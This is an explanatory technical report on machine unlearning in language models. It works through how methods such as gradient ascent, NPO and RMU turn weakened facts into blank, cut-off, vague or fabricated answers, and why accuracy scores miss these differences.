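# How knowledge unlearning degrades a language model's answers: blanks, truncation, vagueness and fabrication, and how to measure them

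## Unlearning and the forms its damage takes in text

Unlearning changes a trained language model so that it stops producing chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge may be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or a whole field such as the engineering of dangerous viruses. Engineers briefly continue the original model's training with a special objective, and the resulting unlearned model should differ from the original only where they intended. In practice, the change often also weakens the model's knowledge of facts that nobody meant to touch. When a user asks about one of these facts, the model may write nothing, stop early, answer in generalities or state something false.

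### Why people remove knowledge from models

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models memorise parts of their training text, including personal information, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act oblige companies to delete people's data on request. Retraining the model without that data would satisfy the request, but it is usually too expensive.

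Copyright is another motive for unlearning, because a model can reproduce passages from books and articles it has memorised. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using their content without permission, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Unlearning can also target hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get around refusals with specially built prompts. A model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even when such an attack succeeds.

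These purposes call for different kinds of removal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, as a privacy request requires, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept that the examples only sample. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. Most researchers still use "unlearning" for all of these aims, as does this report.

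### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

Unlearning aims to make a model lose the material in a forget set while keeping the material in a retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a widely used small-scale version of this task, *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. The task is then to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from.

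The forget and retain sets are less precisely defined when the target is hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from GitHub as forget text, and general encyclopedia text as retain text.

Most methods combine the two sets in one training objective, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write in essentially this form:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

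Here θ is the model's weights, which training adjusts to minimize L. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which falls as the model predicts that text better, or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have drifted from the original model's. λ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting.

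Giving retention more weight can improve forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues made a model unlearn 10% of the TOFU authors, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and general performance. They suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the forget term removes the particular facts. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered the forgetting score.

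### Five families of methods

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. For readers of the unlearned model's answers, the important difference is whether that loss specifies replacement text.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, which makes the forget text less probable. It does not specify what the model should write instead. The loss has no upper limit, so GA keeps increasing it after the model has stopped producing the answer.

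Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes in the same direction, but multiplies the push for each example by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

where p is the probability the model now gives the forget answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1. With β = 1 it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, so the push fades. NPO specifies no replacement text either.

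Representation misdirection (RMU) operates on the model's hidden representations, whereas NPO operates on its outputs (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026). As Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) define it in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, RMU training moves the activations on forget text, at one chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector and keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model. RMU also has no target text, and the later layers must still produce words from the scrambled internal state.

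In refusal tuning, engineers choose what the model should say. They pair each question about the forget set with a reply such as "I do not know the answer" and train the model to give it. Maini and colleagues used 100 variants of this reply.

Counterfactual tuning also specifies the target text, but that text is an invented answer instead of the true one. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) has a model write several plausible alternatives to each forget answer, then trains towards those and away from the original. It uses several because a model trained on a single alternative tends to repeat it confidently, which creates misinformation.

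In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify GA and NPO as suppression methods and point out that such methods place no explicit constraint on what the model writes. RMU's forget loss doesn't either, so with all three methods the text a user sees on a forgotten topic is a by-product of unlearning.

### One question, seven answers

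Ilse Brandt is an invented astronomer, born in Graz in 1931. Suppose the original model learned these facts and answers questions about them correctly. After unlearning, someone asks the model where and when Ilse Brandt was born. The table gives seven possible responses.

| Form | Answer | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ilse Brandt was born in Graz, Austria, in 1931. | Both facts |
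| Refusal | I don't know where or when Ilse Brandt was born. | Notice that the answer is missing |
| Blank | (no text, or only spaces and line breaks) | Nothing |
| Garbled | born born born of of Brandt Brandt Brandt | Nothing readable |
| Cut off | Ilse Brandt was born in Graz. | One fact of the two |
| Vague | Ilse Brandt was born in Europe in the twentieth century. | A true statement, too broad to use |
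| Fabrication | Ilse Brandt was born in Linz in 1928. | Two false facts |

A strict marker who checks only whether the answer gives both the place and the year would fail all of the last six, but they affect the reader very differently. After a refusal, a blank or a garbled string, the reader knows to look elsewhere. A reader who cared mostly about the place could easily mistake the cut-off answer for a complete one. The fabrication has the same form as the correct answer, and nothing in it warns the reader that it is wrong.

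A multiple-choice test cannot detect most of these differences. Suppose the test asks for Brandt's birthplace and offers A, Linz; B, Graz; C, Salzburg; D, Innsbruck. In the set-up Li and colleagues use, the software takes the letter to which the model gives the highest score as the model's answer. The model writes no text, so it cannot leave the answer blank, stop early or, unless the test adds that option, answer that it does not know. One letter always scores highest, so a model that has lost the fact altogether will still be right about a quarter of the time.

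A model writes an open-ended answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adding each to the text before picking the next, until it produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. It can go wrong at any step, and an early error affects what follows.

Low multiple-choice accuracy therefore doesn't predict what users will read. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. The RMU model made up a description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. Judged by its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, the RMU model had effectively lost the target knowledge. When asked about the same material in question-and-answer form, it refused only 1.36% of the questions, compared with 1.85% for the original model.

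### Intended loss and collateral damage

If Ilse Brandt's biography is in the forget set and the unlearned model no longer gives Graz and 1931, perhaps because it refuses to answer, that is intended loss. If the forget set instead covers another Austrian astronomer, Brandt's facts may be adjacent, meaning close in topic or wording to the forget set but meant to stay. The same failure is then collateral damage, a loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set.

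Collateral damage tends to be worst near that boundary. Maini and colleagues tracked one model as they removed 5% of the TOFU authors using GA plus a retain loss. Its answers' overlap with the reference answers dropped sharply for the invented authors it was supposed to keep, dropped less for real authors, and stayed roughly level for general world facts.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a method that, like RMU, acts on internal activations. On the model Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, accuracy dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, while it held up in college biology and college computer science. The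 researchers note that the encyclopedia text in the retain set could not define exactly where unlearning should stop.

Ye and colleagues measure the trade-off as the ratio of accuracy lost on the retain set to accuracy lost on the forget set. When they removed knowledge of real public figures from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.28 for GA and 1.30 for a plain form of counterfactual tuning, which therefore lost more accuracy on the retain set than on the forget set. The counterfactual method of Mekala and colleagues had a ratio of 0.61. These ratios are based on accuracy, so they measure the amount of damage but not its form.

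### What should the model write about forgotten material?

Researchers largely agree that the model should answer questions from the retain set as well as it did before unlearning, but they hold three different views of the right output on the forget set.

**Text like that of a model never trained on the data.** Maini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues all use as their reference a model trained on everything except the forget set. This standard is appealing for privacy because it puts the person where they would have been if nobody had used their data. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model trained without the forget set can still get some of it right by generalising from other material, in which case the unlearned model should get it right too. If a retained article on the history of Graz mentions Brandt as a native of the city, "Graz" is the right answer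 even though her biography is in the forget set. If no trace of her remains, the reference model may write a fluent wrong guess such as "Linz".

Mekala and colleagues want replies about forgotten people to stay coherent and consistent with the question, even when the content is hallucinated. They count nonsense as a privacy risk because odd behaviour can reveal that somebody removed information. In their tests on 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO passed the benchmark's statistical comparison with the reference model. But when a language model judged whether the replies were sensible and consistent, NPO scored 0.20 and the reference model scored 1.0. The benchmark's comparison did not detect this problem because it uses the probabilities of prewritten sentences rather than the replies the model writes.

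Gu and colleagues want an unlearned model to refuse explicitly, because a made-up answer misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance does, which matters most in fields like medicine. The refusal should hold when the user rephrases the question or asks a mild follow-up. Ye and colleagues found that models they trained on false targets also hallucinated more on unrelated subjects, which is another reason to avoid invented answers.

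A model can refuse to answer questions while retaining the knowledge. Gu and colleagues report that one refusal-tuned model declined many free-text questions but still scored well on the same material in multiple-choice form, so they also require effective forgetting. Yoon and colleagues would add that a blanket refusal can be quite unlike the behaviour of a model that never saw the data.

If the aim is to keep weapons knowledge from an attacker, it hardly matters what the model outputs instead. Li and colleagues measure success by near-random accuracy on hazardous questions. In a small trial, they ran an automated attack on the model Yi-34B, with one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The original model gave the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps of the attack. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which they read as a sign of resilience. Zhang and colleagues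 prefer that an unlearned model behave as if it had never been trained on the forgotten data, but they accept that gibberish or "I don't know" may be tolerable when the only goal is to block undesirable content.

Critics reply that blocked output is weak evidence of removal. Xu and colleagues warn that suppression can leave the knowledge recoverable. The standard is also stricter than it seems, because a damaged answer can still reveal forgotten content. If Brandt is in the forget set, a blank, a garbled string and an invented birthplace would all meet the standard, but the cut-off answer "Ilse Brandt was born in Graz" would not, because it still contains half of the forgotten content.

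## How weakening a fact changes what the model writes

At every position in an answer, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. If unlearning makes the right token less likely, other tokens must become more likely, and the type of failure depends on which ones gain most. The model fabricates if an incorrect fact gains most, gives a vague answer if a broader word does, cuts the answer off if the end-of-text token does, and leaves a blank if a run of spaces or line breaks does.

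### One step of gradient ascent, worked through

The model first computes a raw score, or logit, z for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The training loss for the right token r is −log p_r. Its slope with respect to the right token's own score is p_r − 1, and its slope with respect to any other token's score is that token's probability, p_i. Ordinary training moves the scores against these slopes. Gradient ascent (GA) moves them along the slopes, by a step size η:

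$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq r)$$

The right token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already had.

Suppose the original model has written "Ilse Brandt was born in" and only four tokens can come next. We set the step size η to 5, far larger than a real step, to make the effect visible. The score of "Graz" then falls by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. Each token's new probability is its old probability times e raised to its score change, divided by the sum of these products over all four tokens.

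| Next token | Resulting answer | Before | Score change in step 1 | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | Correct | 0.70 | −1.50 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Linz | Fabrication | 0.15 | +0.75 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Austria | Vague | 0.10 | +0.50 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| End of text | Cut off | 0.05 | +0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

After one step, "Linz" is the most likely token, so software that always picks the top token will print "Linz" every time. Software that samples from the probabilities will still print "Graz" in about one answer in five, so a user who repeats the question may get a correct answer, a vague one and a false one from the same damaged model.

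In the second step, the scores of "Austria" and the end-of-text token rise again, but their probabilities fall because the score of "Linz" rises faster. Each step multiplies the probability ratio p_i/p_j of two wrong tokens i and j by e^{η(p_i − p_j)}, so the most likely wrong token becomes even more likely relative to the others.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) simplifies this by assuming that the wrong tokens' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another as the right token's probability falls. Under that assumption, "Linz" would end at 0.50 and the end-of-text token at 0.17. The exact rule gives 0.83 and 0.03 after two steps, so the simplification understates fabrication here and overstates early stopping.

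Weakening a fact can lead to fabrication, vagueness or a shorter answer, depending on which alternative was already most likely. If "Austria" had started at 0.15 and "Linz" at 0.10, the model would have given the vague answer "Austria" instead of fabricating "Linz". After "born in Graz", the most likely alternative to adding the year may well be a full stop, in which case lowering the year's probability would shorten the answer.

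The effect is strongest when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. That token has almost no probability left to lose, so the push mainly moves probability from the other unlikely tokens to the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration in reinforcement learning, which also pushes down unwanted outputs.

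Real training changes weights that every prompt and position share, rather than adjusting scores one by one, so the four-token example is only a guide. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, to a first approximation, the change in an answer's log-probability is a product of three terms: the push on the scores derived above, a "kernel" that measures how far a weight change made for one text also moves the scores on another, and a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The example leaves out the kernel and has no retain loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the effect of a single negative step may not persist over a whole run in which other training objectives, such as a retain loss, act on the same weights.

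### The same fact in other words

The most probable alternative to a forgotten answer is often a paraphrase of it. Li, Wang and colleagues tested where the probability of forgotten answers goes by unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, they collected many of the model's possible answers to the forget questions and sorted them into bands by probability. A language model used as a judge rated the most probable answers closest in meaning to the originals.

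They then followed each band during training. With both GA and negative preference optimization (NPO), the probable answers at first became more likely, while the exact forget answer became less likely. This gain lasted under NPO but later disappeared under GA as the whole model degraded. When asked what language an invented author writes in, the original model gave a sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model instead answered, "She mainly writes in English."

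A model can still state a slightly weakened fact correctly in different wording. This is a failure to forget if the fact is in the forget set, but may be harmless if it is an adjacent fact. Visible damage is more likely where the answer has few paraphrases. A name or a year usually has none, and the most likely alternatives are other names and years, which would be wrong.

### Why gradient ascent collapses and NPO slows down

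GA lowers a token's score faster as the model forgets it. In the four-token example, the score of "Graz" falls by 1.5 in the first step, 3.9 in the second and 5.0 in the third, by which time the model has almost no chance of writing it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) traces GA's excessive unlearning to this pattern, which arises because the slope of log p contains a factor 1/p that gives most weight to the tokens the model has already forgotten.

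GA also has no natural stopping point, because its loss has no limit. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple two-class model that the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Zhang and colleagues saw the practical result on TOFU, and they call it catastrophic collapse. When they removed 1% of the authors, GA came closest to a retrained model's behaviour at the sixth training step, then deteriorated sharply until the model produced gibberish. Engineers can stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when to stop. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked a GA model about the professions of an invented author's parents, it repeated the word "always" until the output ended.

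NPO damps the push with its weight W, which shrinks as the answer's probability p falls below its original value p₀. Treat "Graz" as the whole answer and set β = 1. The weight is 1 in the first step, 0.48 in the second and 0.05 in the third, and the two methods diverge:

| Next token | Before | GA, three steps | NPO, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 0.70 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Linz | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
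| Austria | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| End of text | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both models have lost the fact. The GA model would output "Linz" almost every time, while the NPO model, with sampling, would still give a vague answer about one time in five.

In a real answer, p is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of ten tokens becomes half as likely, the answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. At β = 1, the push has then nearly vanished. A smaller β delays this, and as β approaches 0, NPO turns into GA.

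NPO's protection also starts late. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured the weights NPO gives to answers during training on TOFU. Most stayed close to 1 throughout the first pass over the forget set, because the model undergoing unlearning starts out identical to the original. Early NPO is therefore almost the same as GA, and general performance can drop before the weights shrink enough to protect it. They also note that the weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how well it was memorised. A weakly memorised answer gets the same initial weight as a firmly memorised one and can end up far less likely than forgetting requires.

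Fan and colleagues' results for removing 5% of the TOFU authors show where the damping helps. The figures measure how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Retained invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GA alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GA with retain loss | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
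| NPO with retain loss | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

NPO did almost no damage to answers about the real authors, unlike GA with a retain loss. It was hardly better than GA on the retained invented authors, who are closest to the forget set. Damping limits how far damage spreads, but in this test it did little to protect closely related facts.

### Probability piled on a few odd tokens

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

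$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens share it. Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token that unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B produce on the WMDP biology questions. It was extremely low for GA and NPO models, which gave very high scores to a few tokens, often rare or unrelated to the question. The original model and the model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) had much flatter scores.

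A model can look honest when its first token confidently selects "I don't know". Gu and colleagues added that answer as a fifth option to each question, and the GA and NPO models chose it often, but only because they preferred the last position, regardless of what they knew. They chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both near the 20% expected by chance.

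NPO's loss, (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), approaches 0 as p does, and both Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues describe it as bounded below. Gu and colleagues are therefore wrong to explain the low entropy partly by saying that NPO's loss is as unbounded as GA's. A likelier cause is that NPO behaves almost like GA early in training. Their entropy measurement is still valid, but it covers only the first token of a multiple-choice answer, so it cannot show how concentrated the model's predictions are in the middle of a paragraph.

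In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to conflict with the squeezing effect. They examined the five most likely next tokens on questions about private information. In Llama-2-7B, the NPO model's top token was the original model's second most likely token, as expected from the squeezing effect, but the GA model had spread its probability over random tokens. Gemma-2-2B originally gave nearly all its probability to one token, but it also ended up with a more even spread.

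The models, questions and training runs differ, and the score rule allows both outcomes. In the four-token example, entropy rises from 1.3 bits to 1.8 after one GA step, as "Graz" stops being the most likely token, and falls to 0.8 after the second, as "Linz" becomes dominant. When the original model has one dominant answer and no alternative is clearly more likely than the rest, as in Gemma's case, the probability can stay spread out for longer. A tester therefore can't infer entropy from which method was used.

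A flat distribution and one sharply peaked on a wrong token need different tests. Repeated sampling from a flat distribution yields different wrong answers, but a peaked one yields the same wrong token almost every time, so agreement between samples is not evidence that the model knows the fact.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues also looked at where in the network the answer goes wrong. They gave the models the start of a sentence about an invented person's mailing address and decoded the most likely next token at each layer. In the original model, general terms such as "address" and "location" appeared along with parts of the actual address. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, but only "at" appeared after that, and the model's output repeated "at" over and over. The earlier layers still represented the topic of the prompt, but the later layers no longer turned it into an answer.

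### Methods that leave the output open and methods that choose it

RMU's forget loss pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction but doesn't specify what the model should write. That direction carries almost no meaning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond forgetting* that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to line up with the direction that represents any given concept. For 4,096-dimensional activations, their bound puts the chance of a cosine similarity above 0.1 at less than one in 100 million. This helps explain why RMU models can be incoherent on one prompt and fluently wrong on another.

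Dang, Nguyen and colleagues then unlearned the WMDP material from Zephyr-7B twice, using a variant of RMU that adds the target vector to the original activations. One run used a random vector, and the other used a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to nearly the same level, 25.4% and 26.5%, but the two models behaved very differently on a separate test made up of negative sentences, which neither run had tried to remove. The model with the random vector labelled 77.1% of these sentences negative, while the model with the sentiment vector labelled only 43.9% negative.

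Gu and colleagues used this freedom to produce refusals. They took an RMU model, averaged its activations as it declined 20 unanswerable questions, and trained the activations on forget text towards that direction. The share of biology questions the model refused rose from 1.4% to 60.9%.

Refusal tuning and counterfactual tuning set the output more directly, by ordinary training on a replacement text. This reverses the score rule, so the target token's score rises by η(1 − p) and every other token's score falls by η times its own probability. If the invented target in the Brandt example is "Linz", one step with η = 5 raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.99 and lowers that of "Graz" from 0.70 to 0.002. The updates shrink as the target's probability approaches 1, so the loss doesn't run away as it does with GA.

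The replacement can also be vague. Xu, Zhao and colleagues train models on answers that are relevant to the question but deliberately unspecific. When asked how fans can contact an invented person, their model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" and omit the e-mail address. This vagueness is intended on the forget set, but it is unintended damage if the same phrasing appears in answers about adjacent people.

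Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set also said it in reply to common-sense questions. Invented answers can likewise carry over to unrelated topics. Refusals can also be too narrow. Gu and colleagues observed that refusal tuning tends to link the refusal to particular wordings, so the model often fails to refuse when a user rephrases the question.

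### How the damage reaches other facts

A language model doesn't store each fact in its own separate set of weights. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use the example "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by weakening the model's representation of "capital" or its tendency to follow "is" with an answer. The last two changes would affect many other sentences.

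They report that unlearning the Paris sentence disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. This figure is the cosine similarity, 0.84, between the weight change that would unlearn "Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B and the change that would unlearn "Madrid". A value of 1 would mean that the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 that they are perpendicular. The researchers did not measure whether the model's recall of Madrid fell.

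The similarity does predict damage, within limits. If g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of the two sentences' losses with respect to the weights, a small step that unlearns Paris raises the loss on Madrid by about η g₁·g₂ and the loss on Paris by η‖g₁‖². The ratio is

$$\frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2} = \cos(g_1, g_2)\,\frac{\lVert g_2 \rVert}{\lVert g_1 \rVert}$$

which equals 84% only if the two slopes have the same length, and only for a small first step. Over a full run the figure could be higher or lower, and a retain set containing the Madrid sentence would counteract the damage.

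The overlap is so large because each weight change depends on activations and error signals, and Sondej and Yang found that both were very similar across sentences of the same form. Most of what the activations represent is general, and only a small part is specific to France or Spain. For a single token, the change to a layer is the product of the activation entering the layer and the error signal coming back to it. The cosine similarity of two such changes is therefore the similarity of the activations times that of the error signals. If each were 0.9, the changes would have a similarity of 0.81.

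Overlap drops quickly as text becomes less related to the forget text. It was around 8% for unrelated facts, such as the chemical composition of salt or diamond, and slightly below zero for an ordinary sentence about a quiet library. Overlap also depends on wording. The German version of the Paris sentence had an overlap of 54%, the Russian version 16% and the Portuguese version 4%. An adjacent fact is therefore most at risk when it shares both the relation and the phrasing of the forget text.

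Sondej and Yang also tested whether the shared part of the change causes the disruption. They used a third sentence, about Rome and Italy, to find the rows and columns of a weight matrix that such sentences have in common, and left those out of the Paris update. This reduced disruption of the Madrid fact to 5% of the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris sentence, compared with 33% when they filtered out individual weights.

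When an update makes the answer "Madrid" less likely, what the model writes depends on the alternatives it had at that point. It will tend to name Barcelona if that was a strong second choice, or become vague if it leaned towards a general phrase about Spain. The same unlearning run can therefore produce fabrications for some adjacent facts and vague or cut-off answers for others. In severe cases, the model favours a few odd tokens so strongly that it writes them instead of any of these alternatives. The NPO model that Gu and colleagues tested answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model and 1,597 for the RMU model.

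## What accuracy, word-overlap and fluency scores miss

Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, counts every failure the same way, whether the answer is blank, vague or false.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the original model correctly answered 200 questions about adjacent facts. Two unlearned models, A and B, each still answer 140 of them correctly, so both have an accuracy of 70%. They fail on the other 60 in very different ways.

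| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 140 |
| Blank or garbled | 40 | 2 |
| Cut off | 5 | 3 |
| Vague | 10 | 15 |
| Fabricated | 5 | 40 |

Model A gives 145 specific, complete answers, which users are likely to believe, and 5 of them are false (3.4%). Model B gives 180, of which 40 are false (22.2%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. As a share of all 200 questions, fabrications have a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6% for model A and 15% to 26% for model B.

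To compare the models with a single number, the tester has to decide how bad each failure is. If a fabrication costs f and every other failure costs m, the totals are

$$C_A = 55m + 5f, \qquad C_B = 20m + 40f$$

With f = 10 and m = 1, model A's total penalty is 105 and model B's is 420. Model B's total exceeds model A's by 35(f − m), so model B is worse whenever the penalty for a fabrication is larger than the penalty for a missing answer. The choice of 10 only affects how much worse it is.

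The ranking reverses if a missing answer is the worse error. Suppose the questions ask which drugs a medicine interacts with, and a pharmacist looks up every interaction the model names. The pharmacist will check a false answer in the reference book, where the real interaction is easy to find, but may not look anything up after a blank. With a penalty of 10 for each missing answer and 1 for each fabrication, model A's total is 555 and model B's is 240.

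Missing answers need not all carry the same penalty, either. If vague and cut-off answers have a penalty of 1 and fabrications a penalty of 10, model A becomes the worse choice once the penalty for a blank or garbled answer exceeds about 9.3.

### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is easy to measure, especially on multiple-choice tests, where nobody has to grade any text. It is also repeatable, because the same model and questions give practically the same result each time. Researchers have published results on tests such as MMLU for years, so scores can be compared across studies. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports MMLU mainly to allow such comparisons, but advises against using it to measure how useful a model remains.

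A broad accuracy test can also catch damage that a narrow one misses. Singh and colleagues removed facts about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After representation misdirection (RMU), the model's accuracy on questions about related topics (the retain set) fell only from 60.1% to 59.1%, but its score on MMLU, which covers many subjects, fell from 59.6% to 49.6%.

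A drop in MMLU is good evidence of damage, but a steady score is only weak evidence that a model is undamaged. In the same experiment, two other models, unlearned with SimNPO and JensUn, both scored 57.7%. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimization (NPO) that leaves out the comparison with the original model. JensUn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to answer "No idea" about the forget set.

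Singh and colleagues then had a language model compare each model's replies to general instructions with the original model's. They counted a tie as half a win, so a model that writes as well as the original has a win rate of 0.5. JensUn scored 0.48 and SimNPO 0.10. SimNPO's replies were also very repetitive, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU cannot detect.

### Damage near the forgotten material

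Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They took keywords from the forget text and had a language model write a general question about each one. For example, instructions for a pipe bomb could lead to a question about the use of potassium nitrate in agriculture. They removed questions that the forget text could help answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. A 1 typically meant an incomplete or unreadable answer.

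They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology material and 105 adjacent questions. They tested three other methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons and 161 adjacent questions:

- gradient ascent (GA) with a KL term, a retain loss that penalises drift from the original model;
- LLMU, which combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set and on forget prompts paired with irrelevant answers;
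- NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Mean adjacent grade before | Mean adjacent grade after | Adjacent answers with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.585 | 0.574 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% |
| GA with KL term | 0.535 | 0.516 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% |
| LLMU | 0.535 | 0.512 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% |
| NPO | 0.535 | 0.536 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% |

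Neither original model received the lowest grade on any adjacent question. After unlearning, MMLU changed by less than 0.03 in every case and rose slightly for NPO. The RMU row is not directly comparable with the others because its model, forget material and questions are different.

The mean grade also doesn't show whether a method ruined some answers completely or made many of them worse. Without the answers that received the lowest grade, RMU's average is about 7.4, close to the original model's 7.8. Most of its answers therefore either broke down completely or stayed nearly as good as before. NPO's average without those answers is only about 4.9, compared with 7.3 before unlearning. Its answers broke down less often than those of the other two methods on the same model, but many of its readable answers were worse than before. The grades don't show whether these answers were vague, incomplete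 or false.

Even the lowest grade covers more than one kind of failure. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GA model generated "here" over and over. When asked how to keep teeth healthy, the LLMU model generated a grammatical sentence about eating raw fish. A user would recognise either answer as useless, but a test for repeated words would catch only the first.

#### Where the 98.7% figure comes from

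Ko and colleagues also report that the RMU model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of a second set of questions. They chose these questions because they made the model fail, so the figure does not show how often it fails in ordinary use.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write such questions, giving it the top reward for a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish. They kept only the questions that earned this reward, 1,627 of them for RMU, then removed unsuitable and similar ones until 75 were left. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 74 of those 75.

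The result shows that the failures are real and recur. The original model never received the lowest grade on any of the 75 questions. But the result doesn't show how often users would encounter such questions. The adjacent-question rates are more informative because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned models' answers, though these rates apply only to questions close to the forget material.

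For RMU, the search mostly found failures on questions about viruses, vaccines and related research. For the other three methods, it also found failures on questions about food, folklore, entertainment and everyday life, far from the material the researchers had tried to remove.

#### How the damage varies between runs

Much of the damage can appear late in training. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget prompts, and only 0.6% of its adjacent answers had the lowest grade. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers had the lowest grade. A comparison of methods therefore depends heavily on when the engineers stop training.

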